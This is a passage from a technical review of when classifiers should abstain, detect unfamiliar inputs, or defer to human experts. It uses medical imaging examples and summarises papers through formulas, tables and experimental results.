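$$\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j\log\left(k\,\hat p_j+\hat p_0\right),$$

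where $p_j$ is the true probability of class $j$, $\hat p_j$ is the network's output for it, and a higher $k$ rewards answering. Their theory assumes that the $p_j$ are known, in which case no epistemic uncertainty remains.

If a borderline nodule is equally likely to belong to either of two classes and $k=1.5$, splitting the output evenly between the classes scores $\log 0.75$, which is negative, while putting everything on the abstain output scores 0. The network should therefore abstain even when the classes are known to be equally likely and the regret is zero. In their illustration with three classes, the system likewise abstains mostly near the class boundaries, where classes tend to overlap.

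The system may still be useful. Butt and colleagues tested it on 266,170 reports of problems with medical devices, which it had to sort by severity. When it answered only about 90% of the test reports, its accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.2%. But any score that tracks the chance of error would raise accuracy this way, so the result does not show that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. A manufacturer that took the score's name literally might pay for more training data to resolve cases that are inherently ambiguous.

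### One family of optimal rules

A hospital may care about both quantities, for example because it wants few errors for its patients and also wants evidence that its classifier is close to the best available. Paplhám and colleagues proved in 2026 that the total rule and the regret rule are the two ends of a single family. Suppose that the hospital wants to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the average risk of the answered cases below $r$ and their average regret below $\gamma$. Let $A(x)$ be the true data uncertainty, meaning the risk of the ideal predictor, and $E(x)$ the true regret. Every optimal policy then answers exactly when

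$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1,$$

for some weight $\lambda$ and threshold $\tau$. The same family is optimal if the hospital instead fixes the share of cases to answer and a limit on either risk or regret, and minimises the other. The theorem assumes that ties in the weighted sum have probability zero.

The proof puts a price on each limit. An answered case uses up some of the risk allowance if its risk $A(x)+E(x)$ is above $r$, and adds to the allowance if it is below. The same goes for regret and $\gamma$. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the prices of the two allowances, measured in answered cases, an answer is worthwhile when its net price is at most 1:

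$$\nu_1\big(A(x)+E(x)-r\big)+\nu_2\big(E(x)-\gamma\big)\le 1.$$

Collecting the terms gives $A(x)$ a weight of $\nu_1$ and $E(x)$ a weight of $\nu_1+\nu_2$. Dividing by the sum of the weights leads to

$$\lambda=\frac{\nu_1+\nu_2}{2\nu_1+\nu_2}.$$

A limit that doesn't bind has a Lagrange multiplier of zero. If only the risk limit binds, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the policy is the total rule. If only the regret limit binds, $\lambda$ is 1 and the policy is the regret rule. When the two multipliers are equal, $\lambda$ is 2/3, so regret counts twice as much as noise. For any of these goals, the weight on regret is at least as large as the weight on noise, because regret counts towards both limits and noise counts only towards the risk limit.

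Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the classifier predicts the same split, so under log loss the noise is 0.69 nats and the regret is 0. Everyone agrees that the second shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the noise is 0 and the regret is 0.60 nats. A system that must abstain on one image should abstain on the first under the total rule and on the second under the regret rule. The order reverses at a $\lambda$ of about 0.54, so even a modest emphasis on regret changes the choice. Under zero-one loss there would be no trade-off, because the classifier already gives the right answer for the second image.

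### Whether two scores help in practice

The theorem gives the clearest reason so far to estimate the two components separately. A system with accurate scores for both could serve any of these goals by changing one weight, whereas a single score would generally serve only one goal. But the theorem assumes the true components are known. Paplhám and colleagues also tested how close current methods' scores come to the optimum.

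They used the image collections with repeated labels described earlier. For each method, they tried many weighted sums of its two scores, including sums with negative weights, and measured how far the resulting trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret fell short of the best possible. This gap is 0 for an optimal method and 1 for a random ordering. They then compared the gap for the weighted sums with the gap for the method's best single score, whether aleatoric, epistemic or total.

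On most of the collections, risk and regret rank the images so similarly that a single accurate score would be almost optimal for every goal. Those collections can't show whether separate scores help. The table covers the three collections where the rankings differ most. It gives medians over the methods for networks trained on the annotators' shares.

| | Pig | Treeversity#6 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
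| Regret as a share of risk | 34% | 23% | 5% |
| Correlation of true risk and regret | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Gap with the best weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Reduction compared with the best single score | 4% | 9% | 38% |
| Agreement of regret rankings between two training runs | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

Using two scores shrank the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6. These figures are too favorable because the researchers chose the weights using the test images, which a hospital could not do. The largest reduction on Treeversity#6 was 22%, with BatchEnsemble, an ensemble method whose members share most of their parameters.

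QualityMRI looks like an exception, and it is the collection where separate scores should matter most. But the rankings of methods by how well they identified regret were unrelated across training runs, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 38%.

On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric score ranked images by their true log-loss regret better than the epistemic score did for thirteen of the fourteen methods, though often only slightly. A developer applying the regret rule would therefore usually have done worse by thresholding the epistemic score instead of the aleatoric one. True noise and regret are highly correlated on those images, so a good estimate of one can serve as an estimate of the other. For now, a system that has to abstain at a fixed penalty loses little by using total uncertainty alone. Anyone who needs the regret rule should check each score against repeated labels before relying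 on it.

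## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a clerk files an abdominal scan as a lung scan, and the classifier reports a 97% chance that it shows a malignant lung nodule. The system should abstain, because any answer about a lung nodule would be wrong. It should also abstain on a lung nodule that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being malignant. But if abstaining has a loss of 0.3, the system should answer when that chance is 75%. No confidence threshold produces all three decisions, because one high enough to make the system abstain on the abdominal scan also makes it abstain on every lung scan where the classifier is less than 97% sure.

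Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain how a classifier can be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has some of the features typical of dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog. Its confidence reflects how sure it is which known label applies, not whether any of them does. The opposite mistake is also common, as in the noisy-digit experiment, where entropy was high for familiar images because they were hard to read.

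The Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with those of the training images, does not fully solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs. In networks trained on ImageNet, restricting the distance to the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped most with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the borderline nodule, because the archive holds hundreds like it.

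### Which errors count

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study systems that receive a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. They count two kinds of error among the accepted answers: wrong answers on familiar inputs and any answer on an outlier. Rejecting a familiar input is a mistake only if the classifier would have got it right. The system has to recognise both likely errors and outliers, but Xia and Bouganis point out that confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty may do no harm, because the system should reject both.

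Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule from the loss in each situation.

| | Familiar input | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | Depends on the answer; $r(x)$ on average | $\varepsilon_2$ |
| System abstains | $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_3$ |

Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers among all inputs, and let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the densities of familiar inputs and outliers at $x$, meaning how common inputs like $x$ are in each group. Answering is better than abstaining when

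$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2<(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$\text{answer if}\quad r(x)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}<\varepsilon_1.$$

The density ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$, multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, gives the odds that the input is an outlier. The score is therefore the expected loss on a familiar input plus those odds times the extra loss from answering an outlier. Without outliers, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

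Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derive a rule of the same form in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). They also describe the opposite extreme, where errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty and only the density ratio matters. As with Chow's rule, a hospital can set targets instead of losses, such as accepting at least 70% of lung scans and at most 20% of outliers. Franc and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of risk and density ratio is still optimal, with the weight determined by the targets.

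For the three scans, suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, rejecting a lung scan has a loss of 0.3, and rejecting a misfiled scan has a loss of 0. Clerks misfile 1% of scans. Images like the abdominal scan are 990 times as common among misfiled scans as among lung scans, so the odds that this scan is misfiled are 10 to 1. For each of the two nodule scans, this density ratio is about 0.01, so the odds are about 1 to 10,000.

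| | 75% nodule | Borderline nodule | Abdominal scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Risk if familiar, $r(x)$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Odds of being misfiled | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Two-part score | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10.03 |
| Decision by confidence alone | Answer | Abstain | Answer |
| Decision by density ratio alone | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| Decision by two-part score | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |

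Ranked by confidence, the abdominal scan is the safest of the three to answer, but answering it has an expected loss of 0.91, compared with 0.03 for abstaining.

The two-part rule still compares total expected losses, which now account for the chance that the classifier's probabilities do not apply to the input. A system that could compute this total would not need a second score, but a classifier trained only on familiar inputs cannot estimate the chance that an input is an outlier.

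Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a classifier's confidence can fail completely to detect outliers, even when they are closely related to the familiar classes. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of a disease missing from the training data, a 9% chance of a malignant nodule and a 1% chance of a benign one. A classifier trained only on the last two diagnoses rescales their chances to add up to 100%, so its confidence in malignancy is 90%. If the two known diagnoses are equally likely, its confidence is 50% whether the chance of the missing disease is 0 or 99%.

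In a simulation by Franc and colleagues, a classifier sorted points on a line into three overlapping classes. A quarter of all points were outliers, clustered at the centre of one class, where the classifier's confidence was fairly high. The system had to accept at least 70% of familiar points and at most 20% of outliers. No threshold on confidence alone could meet both targets, even though the classifier used the true class probabilities. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted familiar points. Combining the two scores reduced the error rate to 13.3%.

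### What a second score adds in practice

The simulation uses the true density ratio, which real systems don't have. Developers usually replace it with a score based on the network's features or raw outputs. These scores can be worse than confidence at finding ordinary mistakes. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based scores detected unfamiliar medical images better than confidence did, but predicted the network's errors less well.

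Xia and Bouganis proposed a way to add such a score without losing the information in the classifier's confidence. If $S_1$ is the confidence, with a maximum of 1, and $S_2$ is a score that is lower for unusual features, their combined confidence is

$$C=-(1-S_1)\left(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\right).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the familiar data. When the features look normal, the exponential is close to zero and the score ranks inputs by confidence alone. As they look more unusual, the exponential grows and magnifies the classifier's uncertainty, $1-S_1$. Unlike the optimal sum, this score ignores unfamiliarity when the classifier is completely certain, because $1-S_1$ is then zero.

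They tested their method, SIRC, on a network trained to recognise 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. The table shows how many of the network's mistakes and how many outliers got through when the threshold let through 95% of its correct answers. The outlier figures are averages over nine other image collections. The "residual" measures the part of an image's features that lies outside the usual range of variation in the training data. Other researchers designed the Energy and ViM scores to detect outliers.

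| Score | Mistakes accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52% | 43% |
| Confidence and residual (SIRC) | 52% | 35% |
| Entropy | 54% | 38% |
| Entropy and residual (SIRC) | 54% | 30% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |

Adding the residual reduced the share of accepted outliers by about eight percentage points and left the share of accepted mistakes about the same. Energy and ViM also accepted fewer outliers than plain confidence, but they accepted many more of the network's mistakes. The best method therefore depends on how common outliers are and how serious each kind of error is. Xia and Bouganis found that plain confidence was best when mistakes on familiar images accounted for most of the risk.

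Results also varied widely around the average, and adding the residual helped most with images that were obviously unfamiliar. With entropy alone, the system accepted 52% of images of random noise, and adding the residual cut this to 5%. For photographs from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 it was trained on, the share stayed between 58% and 59%.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found the same pattern with newer methods. Their system accepts an input only if its confidence and an outlier score each pass a separate threshold. They measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong or given to outliers, averaged over every possible acceptance rate for familiar images. "Near" outliers resemble the training images, and "far" ones, such as textures or handwritten digits, do not.

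| Familiar images | Outliers | Confidence alone | With the best second score | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 20.3% | 19.6% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 36.8% | 31.3% | 15% |
| ImageNet | Near | 24.1% | 22.6% | 6% |
| ImageNet | Far | 9.8% | 7.7% | 21% |

These reductions are optimistic because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

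Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images with handwritten digits as the outliers. They reported the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system accepts many of the familiar images it classifies correctly and few other images.

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds in hindsight |
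|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Outlier score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen in advance, using both scores was 1.1 points better than using the outlier score alone. Knowing the best thresholds for the new outliers would have added another 5.9 points. If a hospital cannot predict which unfamiliar scans will arrive, setting the thresholds may be a bigger problem than lacking a second score.

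Improving the classifier helped more than adding a second score. With standard training on CIFAR-100, adding the best second score to confidence raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 for near outliers and from 57.0 to 59.2 for far ones, with the thresholds that worked best in hindsight. A training recipe that Li, Sha and colleagues call SURE+, which includes stronger distortions of the training images, reached 70.7 and 61.4 with confidence alone. It also raised accuracy on familiar images from 77.3% to 81.7%.

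Combining two scores helps little when a network already makes few mistakes. Franc and colleagues combined confidence with an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the combination had an error rate of 0.65% on accepted familiar images, compared with 0.68% for confidence alone and 0.67% for distance alone.

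### Unfamiliar but still right

In all these experiments the outliers belong to none of the known classes, so every answer on them is wrong. The same is true of the abdominal scan, but a lung scan from an unfamiliar machine can still be classified correctly, because the nodule is still either malignant or benign. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) therefore distinguishes errors on inputs with new labels from errors on unusual inputs with known labels. It argues that a system should reject likely errors whatever their cause, because rejecting everything unfamiliar also throws away correct answers.

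The two-part rule can take this into account through $\varepsilon_2$, the loss from answering an unfamiliar input. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that a scan came from the new machine, its risk would be 0.03 if it came from an old one, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3 in both cases. If the classifier's answers on scans like this from the new machine are wrong with probability $e$, the system should answer when

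$$0.03+10\,(e-0.3)<0.3,$$

that is, when $e$ is below about 33%. If the classifier is wrong on only 10% of such scans, the system should answer even when it is sure that the machine is new. Franc and colleagues assume that answering an outlier always costs more than rejecting it, which would not be true here.

How much the inputs have changed is a poor guide to $e$. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial images in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained normalizing flows, generative models that can calculate the density of any image, on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They used the flows to generate new images and to calculate the exact true class probabilities of each image and the KL divergence between the original images and a changed set.

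| Change to the images | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class shares moved from equal to between 40/35/25 and 70/20/10 | 0.018 to 0.293 | 97.4% to 97.7% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 | Comparable | About 77% |

Across all the changes tested, a straight-line fit on the divergence explained only 4% of the variation in lost accuracy. Changing the class shares doesn't alter how each class looks, so the features the classifier learned still work, but noise damages them.

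At a 70% share, images of the most common class appear 2.1 times as often as before, but none of them looks unfamiliar. The experiment therefore doesn't include the most useful test, which would use unfamiliar-looking images that the classifier still gets right.

The classes also barely overlap, so even a perfect classifier would be wrong on only 0.23% of the images. With more data uncertainty, a change in class shares can matter a lot. Suppose half of the nodules in the training data were malignant, and the classifier gives an image that fits both diagnoses equally well a 0.5 probability of malignancy. At a clinic where 70% of nodules are malignant, the correct probability for the same image is 0.7. The classifier would still output 0.5, and a system with an abstention threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would make the wrong choice.

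### More data does not make an outlier familiar

Epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for the density ratio, although both should be high far from the training data. Paplhám and colleagues, citing Li, Lu and colleagues, point out that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, whereas the density ratio does not. The ratio compares how common an input is in two sources, and collecting more inputs from one source does not change how common that input is in either.

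The earlier example of a line through ten points shows the difference. Suppose that outliers follow the same normal distribution as the familiar inputs, but centred on 4 instead of 0. At $x=4$ the density ratio is

$$\frac{p_O(4)}{p_I(4)}=\frac{e^0}{e^{-4^2/2}}=e^8\approx 3{,}000,$$

however many familiar points the system has seen. The regret there was 1.45 with ten points, but it falls towards zero as more familiar points fix the slope and intercept of the line.

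Whether the system should answer at 4 depends on whether the same line holds there. If it does, the input's unfamiliarity is no reason to abstain, although the noise may be. If the true pattern bends beyond the familiar range, the system's estimate of zero regret is wrong, and more data from the familiar range will only make it more confident in the wrong line. Observing a few outcomes near 4 could reveal the bend.

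Epistemic uncertainty doesn't always vanish. In Young's example of the hidden bit, it stays at one bit because the familiar data contain no information about inputs of the other type. It vanishes at 4 because the system assumes that one line covers both regions.

Even on familiar inputs, how much regret falls with more training data depends on the network. Khorasani and colleagues measured the regret of several networks under log loss. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, regret fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats for one convolutional network, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 nats for a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs far more data.

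Paplhám and colleagues illustrate how much the goals can differ with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know every relevant quantity exactly. To minimise risk, the system should abstain where the noise is high. To minimise regret, it should abstain where its predictions are furthest from the true curve, and to detect outliers, it should flag the region where training points are scarce. These regions are largely different, so even with perfect scores, the inputs to reject would depend on the goal.

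## Handing a case to a human expert

A radiologist who takes over a case from a classifier can also be wrong, more often on some cases than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", which trains a system to account for those mistakes. They give the example of a classifier that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the classifier should decide.

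### The objective and the rule

Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system hands over case $i$ and 0 if it answers. Let $\hat y_i^M$ and $\hat y_i^H$ be the predictions of the model and the human, and $c$ the cost of asking. The total loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell\big(y_i,\hat y_i^M\big)+s_i\big(\ell(y_i,\hat y_i^H)+c\big)\Big].$$

If the human's loss were the same on every case, handing over would carry a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to ordinary abstention. Otherwise the system should compare the two expected losses case by case:

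$$\text{defer if}\quad L_M(x)>L_H(x)+c.$$

As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this is different from deferring wherever the model is most uncertain. To see how each kind of uncertainty enters the rule, write the model's expected loss as $A(x)+E_M(x)$, the noise plus the model's regret. An expert who sees only the same image faces the same noise, so the expert's loss is $A(x)+E_H(x)$, where $E_H$ is the expert's own regret. If the expert has further information, it removes some amount $V(x)$ of the noise. The rule becomes

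$$\text{defer if}\quad E_M(x)+V(x)-E_H(x)>c.$$

The noise $A(x)$ cancels out. Data uncertainty is a reason to ask only to the extent that the expert has information that reduces it, and the model's regret is a reason to ask only if the expert's regret is smaller. The table applies the rule with the same losses as the earlier loss table, 1 for each error and 0.1 for asking.

| Case and expert | $A$ | $E_M$ | $V$ | $E_H$ | Gain from asking | Decision |
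|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline nodule, expert sees the same image | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Don't ask |
| Borderline nodule, expert has last year's scan | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | Ask |
| Unfamiliar machine, expert has used it for years | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | Ask |
| Unfamiliar machine, expert has never seen such images | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | Don't ask |

The system is wrong half the time in the first row and a quarter of the time in the third, yet it should hand over the case only in the third. High uncertainty of either kind is therefore not enough to justify consulting an expert. Even a small expected error can justify it if the expert is very reliable and the consultation takes little time or money. But the gain can never exceed the model's expected loss, so there is little reason to consult the expert on a case the model almost always gets right.

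The total rule and the regret rule for abstaining are special cases of the rule for handing a case to an expert. That rule reduces to the total rule if the expert is equally likely to be wrong on every case, and to the regret rule if the expert has the same information as the model and uses it perfectly. Real experts rarely fit either description.

### Learning the rule from an expert's record

To apply the rule, a system has to estimate how often the expert is right on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a single network to do this by treating "defer" as one more class. Training a network to minimise the number of errors directly is difficult because a small change in its parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so developers minimise a smoother loss instead. This loss is "consistent" if, with unlimited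 data and a flexible enough network, minimising it gives the decisions with the fewest errors.

Let $q_k$ be the network's output for class $k$, $q_\perp$ its output for "defer", and $m$ the expert's answer. All the outputs add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

$$-\log q_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp(x).$$

The first term always rewards the true class. The second rewards "defer", but only if the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, and the reason is visible in the outputs that minimise it:

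$$q_k(x)=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)},\qquad q_\perp(x)=\frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}.$$

The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best available answer. For the borderline nodule and an expert who is right 95% of the time, the outputs are about 0.26 for each diagnosis and 0.49 for "defer". If the expert is right only half the time, all three outputs are one third, and any expense or delay from asking makes answering the better choice. The network learns these outputs from a record of which cases the expert got right, without estimating either kind of uncertainty separately.

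A simpler method trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. This is also consistent, but it can waste data and capacity. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who always recognised five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate networks. With the full training set, its advantage averaged about one percentage point across experts who knew different numbers of classes. A model trained with their version of the loss that Madras and colleagues had used, which is not consistent, never deferred to the expert.

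In a test with an expert simulated from real people's labels, the best joint method was right on 96.3% of images and the separate networks on 95.1%. But the joint method referred 48% of the images to the expert, while the separate networks referred only 21%. The joint method's 28 extra referrals per hundred images prevented 1.2 errors. The experiment did not penalize referrals, and at these settings the joint method is better only if a referral is less than about 4% as bad as an error.

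### When low confidence is a good enough reason

Many systems defer whenever their own confidence is low, regardless of the expert's record. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this rule with a small network as the system and a larger one, which needs more computation, as the "expert". They show that the rule is optimal if ranking cases by how likely the small network is to be right gives the same order as ranking them by how much more likely it is to be right than the large one. This holds, for example, if the large network is equally likely to be wrong on every case.

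They also identify three situations in which the rankings can come apart, and tested each of them.

- **The expert is a specialist.** They paired a small general network with a larger one that had trained on every dog photograph in ImageNet but as little as 2% of the other photographs. Deferring on low confidence sent the dog specialist pictures of other things.
- **The labels are noisy.** They assigned random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Neither network could do well on those classes, but low confidence sent many of the images to the larger network anyway. This is the borderline nodule in experimental form.
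- **The mix of classes changes.** They trained both networks on few images of most classes and then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, which the small network's confidence did not fully reveal.

In all three situations, a small additional network that learned to predict the expert's advantage gave better accuracy than confidence alone for the same number of referrals. It used only the first network's outputs, so the system could decide whether to refer a case without consulting the expert. Confidence alone did about as well when Jitkrittum and colleagues removed the specialisation, the noise or the change in classes. When the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its strengths became harder to predict, and one version of the learned rule overfit, working on the training images but not on new ones.

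In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) include the expert's strengths in the measure of ambiguity. They imagine two reweighted versions of the data, one emphasising cases the model handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. The system defers when a case is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version. In the variant they recommend in practice, a case's weight is the average of $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$ over its possible labels, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\gamma$ controls how strongly losses count. If every error has a loss of 1 and $\gamma$ is small, this weight is close to the chance of being right. For the borderline nodule, the model and an expert with the same image both have a weight of about 0.5, so the ratio gives no reason to defer. If a nodule has a 90% chance of malignancy and the model calls it benign while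 the expert calls it malignant, the model's weight is about 0.1 and the expert's is about 0.9, so the ratio favours deferring.

Soen and colleagues relate this rule to Chow's rule with "tilted" class probabilities, which lower a label's probability if the expert would get it wrong. On this reading, a case is worth deferring when its labels are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert". But the tilted probabilities can exaggerate the expert's advantage. Suppose the model calls the borderline nodule benign and the expert calls it malignant. With $\gamma=1$, tilting raises the probability of malignancy from 50% to 73%, although the expert is right no more often than the model. The density ratio avoids this mistake because the two weights are still equal. Soen and colleagues prove that, with suitable thresholds, their rule defers a case only if Chow's rule with the tilted probabilities would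 also defer it. In their experiments, the method was competitive with standard ones and held up better when they corrupted the data.

All these methods can use only the information the system has about a case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, note that a human can outperform the best possible predictor only by having extra information, which the system may be unable to observe. Suppose the radiologist has last year's scan for 30% of patients with borderline nodules and is right about 95% of them, but does no better than chance on the others. The system has no data on which patients have an earlier scan. The radiologist is right 63.5% of the time overall, so the system should ask about everyone, at an expected loss of 0.465 per patient. Adding a field to each patient's record that shows whether an earlier scan exists would let the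 system ask only about patients who have one, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.395, and a better estimate of the image's ambiguity could not replace that field.

When several experts are available, the system also has to choose among them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty to determine which labels are still plausible, then sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. This method needs far fewer examples of each expert's work than learned methods do. In a test with seven kinds of skin lesion and nine simulated experts, it used 840 labels per expert, while the learned methods used 8,000. But it defers whenever more than one label is plausible, without checking whether the chosen expert is better than the model, so it would send the borderline nodule to a radiologist even though the radiologist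 can only guess.

### When the deferral rule has never seen such a case

A learned deferral rule also depends on the training data. If a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine, the hospital has no record of how well the classifier or the radiologist performs on such images, so the rule's estimate of which is more accurate may be as unreliable as the classifier's diagnosis. Deferring based on an uncertainty score doesn't require learning when to defer, so it might be more robust.

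Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this idea on 101,442 photographs of the retina. About 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys the optic nerve. They compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty scores. One score came from a single network's confidence, and the other four measured how much predictions varied across an ensemble or across random variations of a network. All the methods used the same type of network. The table shows their performance when they had to answer every time.

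| Method | AUROC | Healthy eyes classified correctly | Glaucoma classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 85.2% | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| Single network's confidence | 81.0% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| SWAG (samples networks near the end of training) | 83.8% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian network | 79.9% | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| Dropout | 82.7% | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| Learned deferral, one stage | 83.6% | 85.0% | 64.3% |
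| Learned deferral, two stages | 81.8% | 98.1% | 44.2% |

Wundram and Baumgartner then let each method defer more and more images and measured its accuracy on the rest, giving equal weight to healthy and diseased eyes. On familiar images, accuracy rose steadily for SWAG, the Bayesian network and the single network's confidence, but fell for dropout. The learned methods improved at first and then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. They were also hard to control, because slightly changing the penalty for deferring could greatly alter how many images they deferred.

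To imitate unfamiliar inputs, the researchers added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference. With noise, the two-stage method became less accurate the more it deferred, because it was handing over images it would have classified correctly. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, and the Bayesian network's scores were so small and close together that choosing a threshold would be impractical. The ensemble and dropout did not improve, even though they also measure variation between predictions. On real photographs from a camera not used in the training data, every method classified so poorly that the researchers did not test deferral.

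The study shows that the two learned methods were fragile, but it doesn't test whether deferring helps patients, because nobody examined the deferred images. An ophthalmologist might struggle with the noisy photographs too. The accuracy measure can also penalise sensible deferrals. The two-stage method mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma and often missed the disease in those it kept, which lowered its score. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut, but a clinic might want a doctor to see most of the diseased eyes.

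*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens after the handover, though for robots and with a stronger control program in place of the human. The robot follows written instructions using camera images, and each situation is scored by how far it lies from the demonstrations the robot trained on. The researchers hand the highest-scoring situations to the stronger program and count the change in successful tasks, which can be negative. If chance affects both programs equally, a handover brings no expected gain, so a score that detects only randomness would show little benefit on this measure.

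On a standard set of household tasks, this score did about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained programs, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. Much of its success came from identifying tasks that the demonstrations covered poorly. When the researchers altered the camera images, instructions or robot state within a task, one version of the score worked better than disagreement for choosing which cases to refer. The stronger program in that test had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, like the radiologist in the third row of the first table, who has used the new machine for years. The result therefore doesn't support referring unfamiliar cases to an expert who has no more experience with them.

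### Telling the clinician why

Treatment decisions come in sequence, so a system also has to decide when to hand over. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare handing over now with waiting one more step. Their system learns a range of plausible models of how patients respond to treatment. For each model it calculates the expected long-term outcome of both options, and it hands over if

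$$P\big(V_{\text{wait}}<V_{\text{now}}-c\big)>\tau,$$

where $V$ is the expected outcome, $c$ the cost of involving the clinician, and $\tau$ a safety threshold. The probability is the share of plausible models in which handing over now is better by more than $c$. Chance variation in how a patient responds is averaged out within each model, so a volatile illness is no reason to hand over unless the clinician would manage it better.

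At the handover, the system shows the clinician the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If $r$ is the final outcome and $\mu$ a plausible model, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\mu)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\mu]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$
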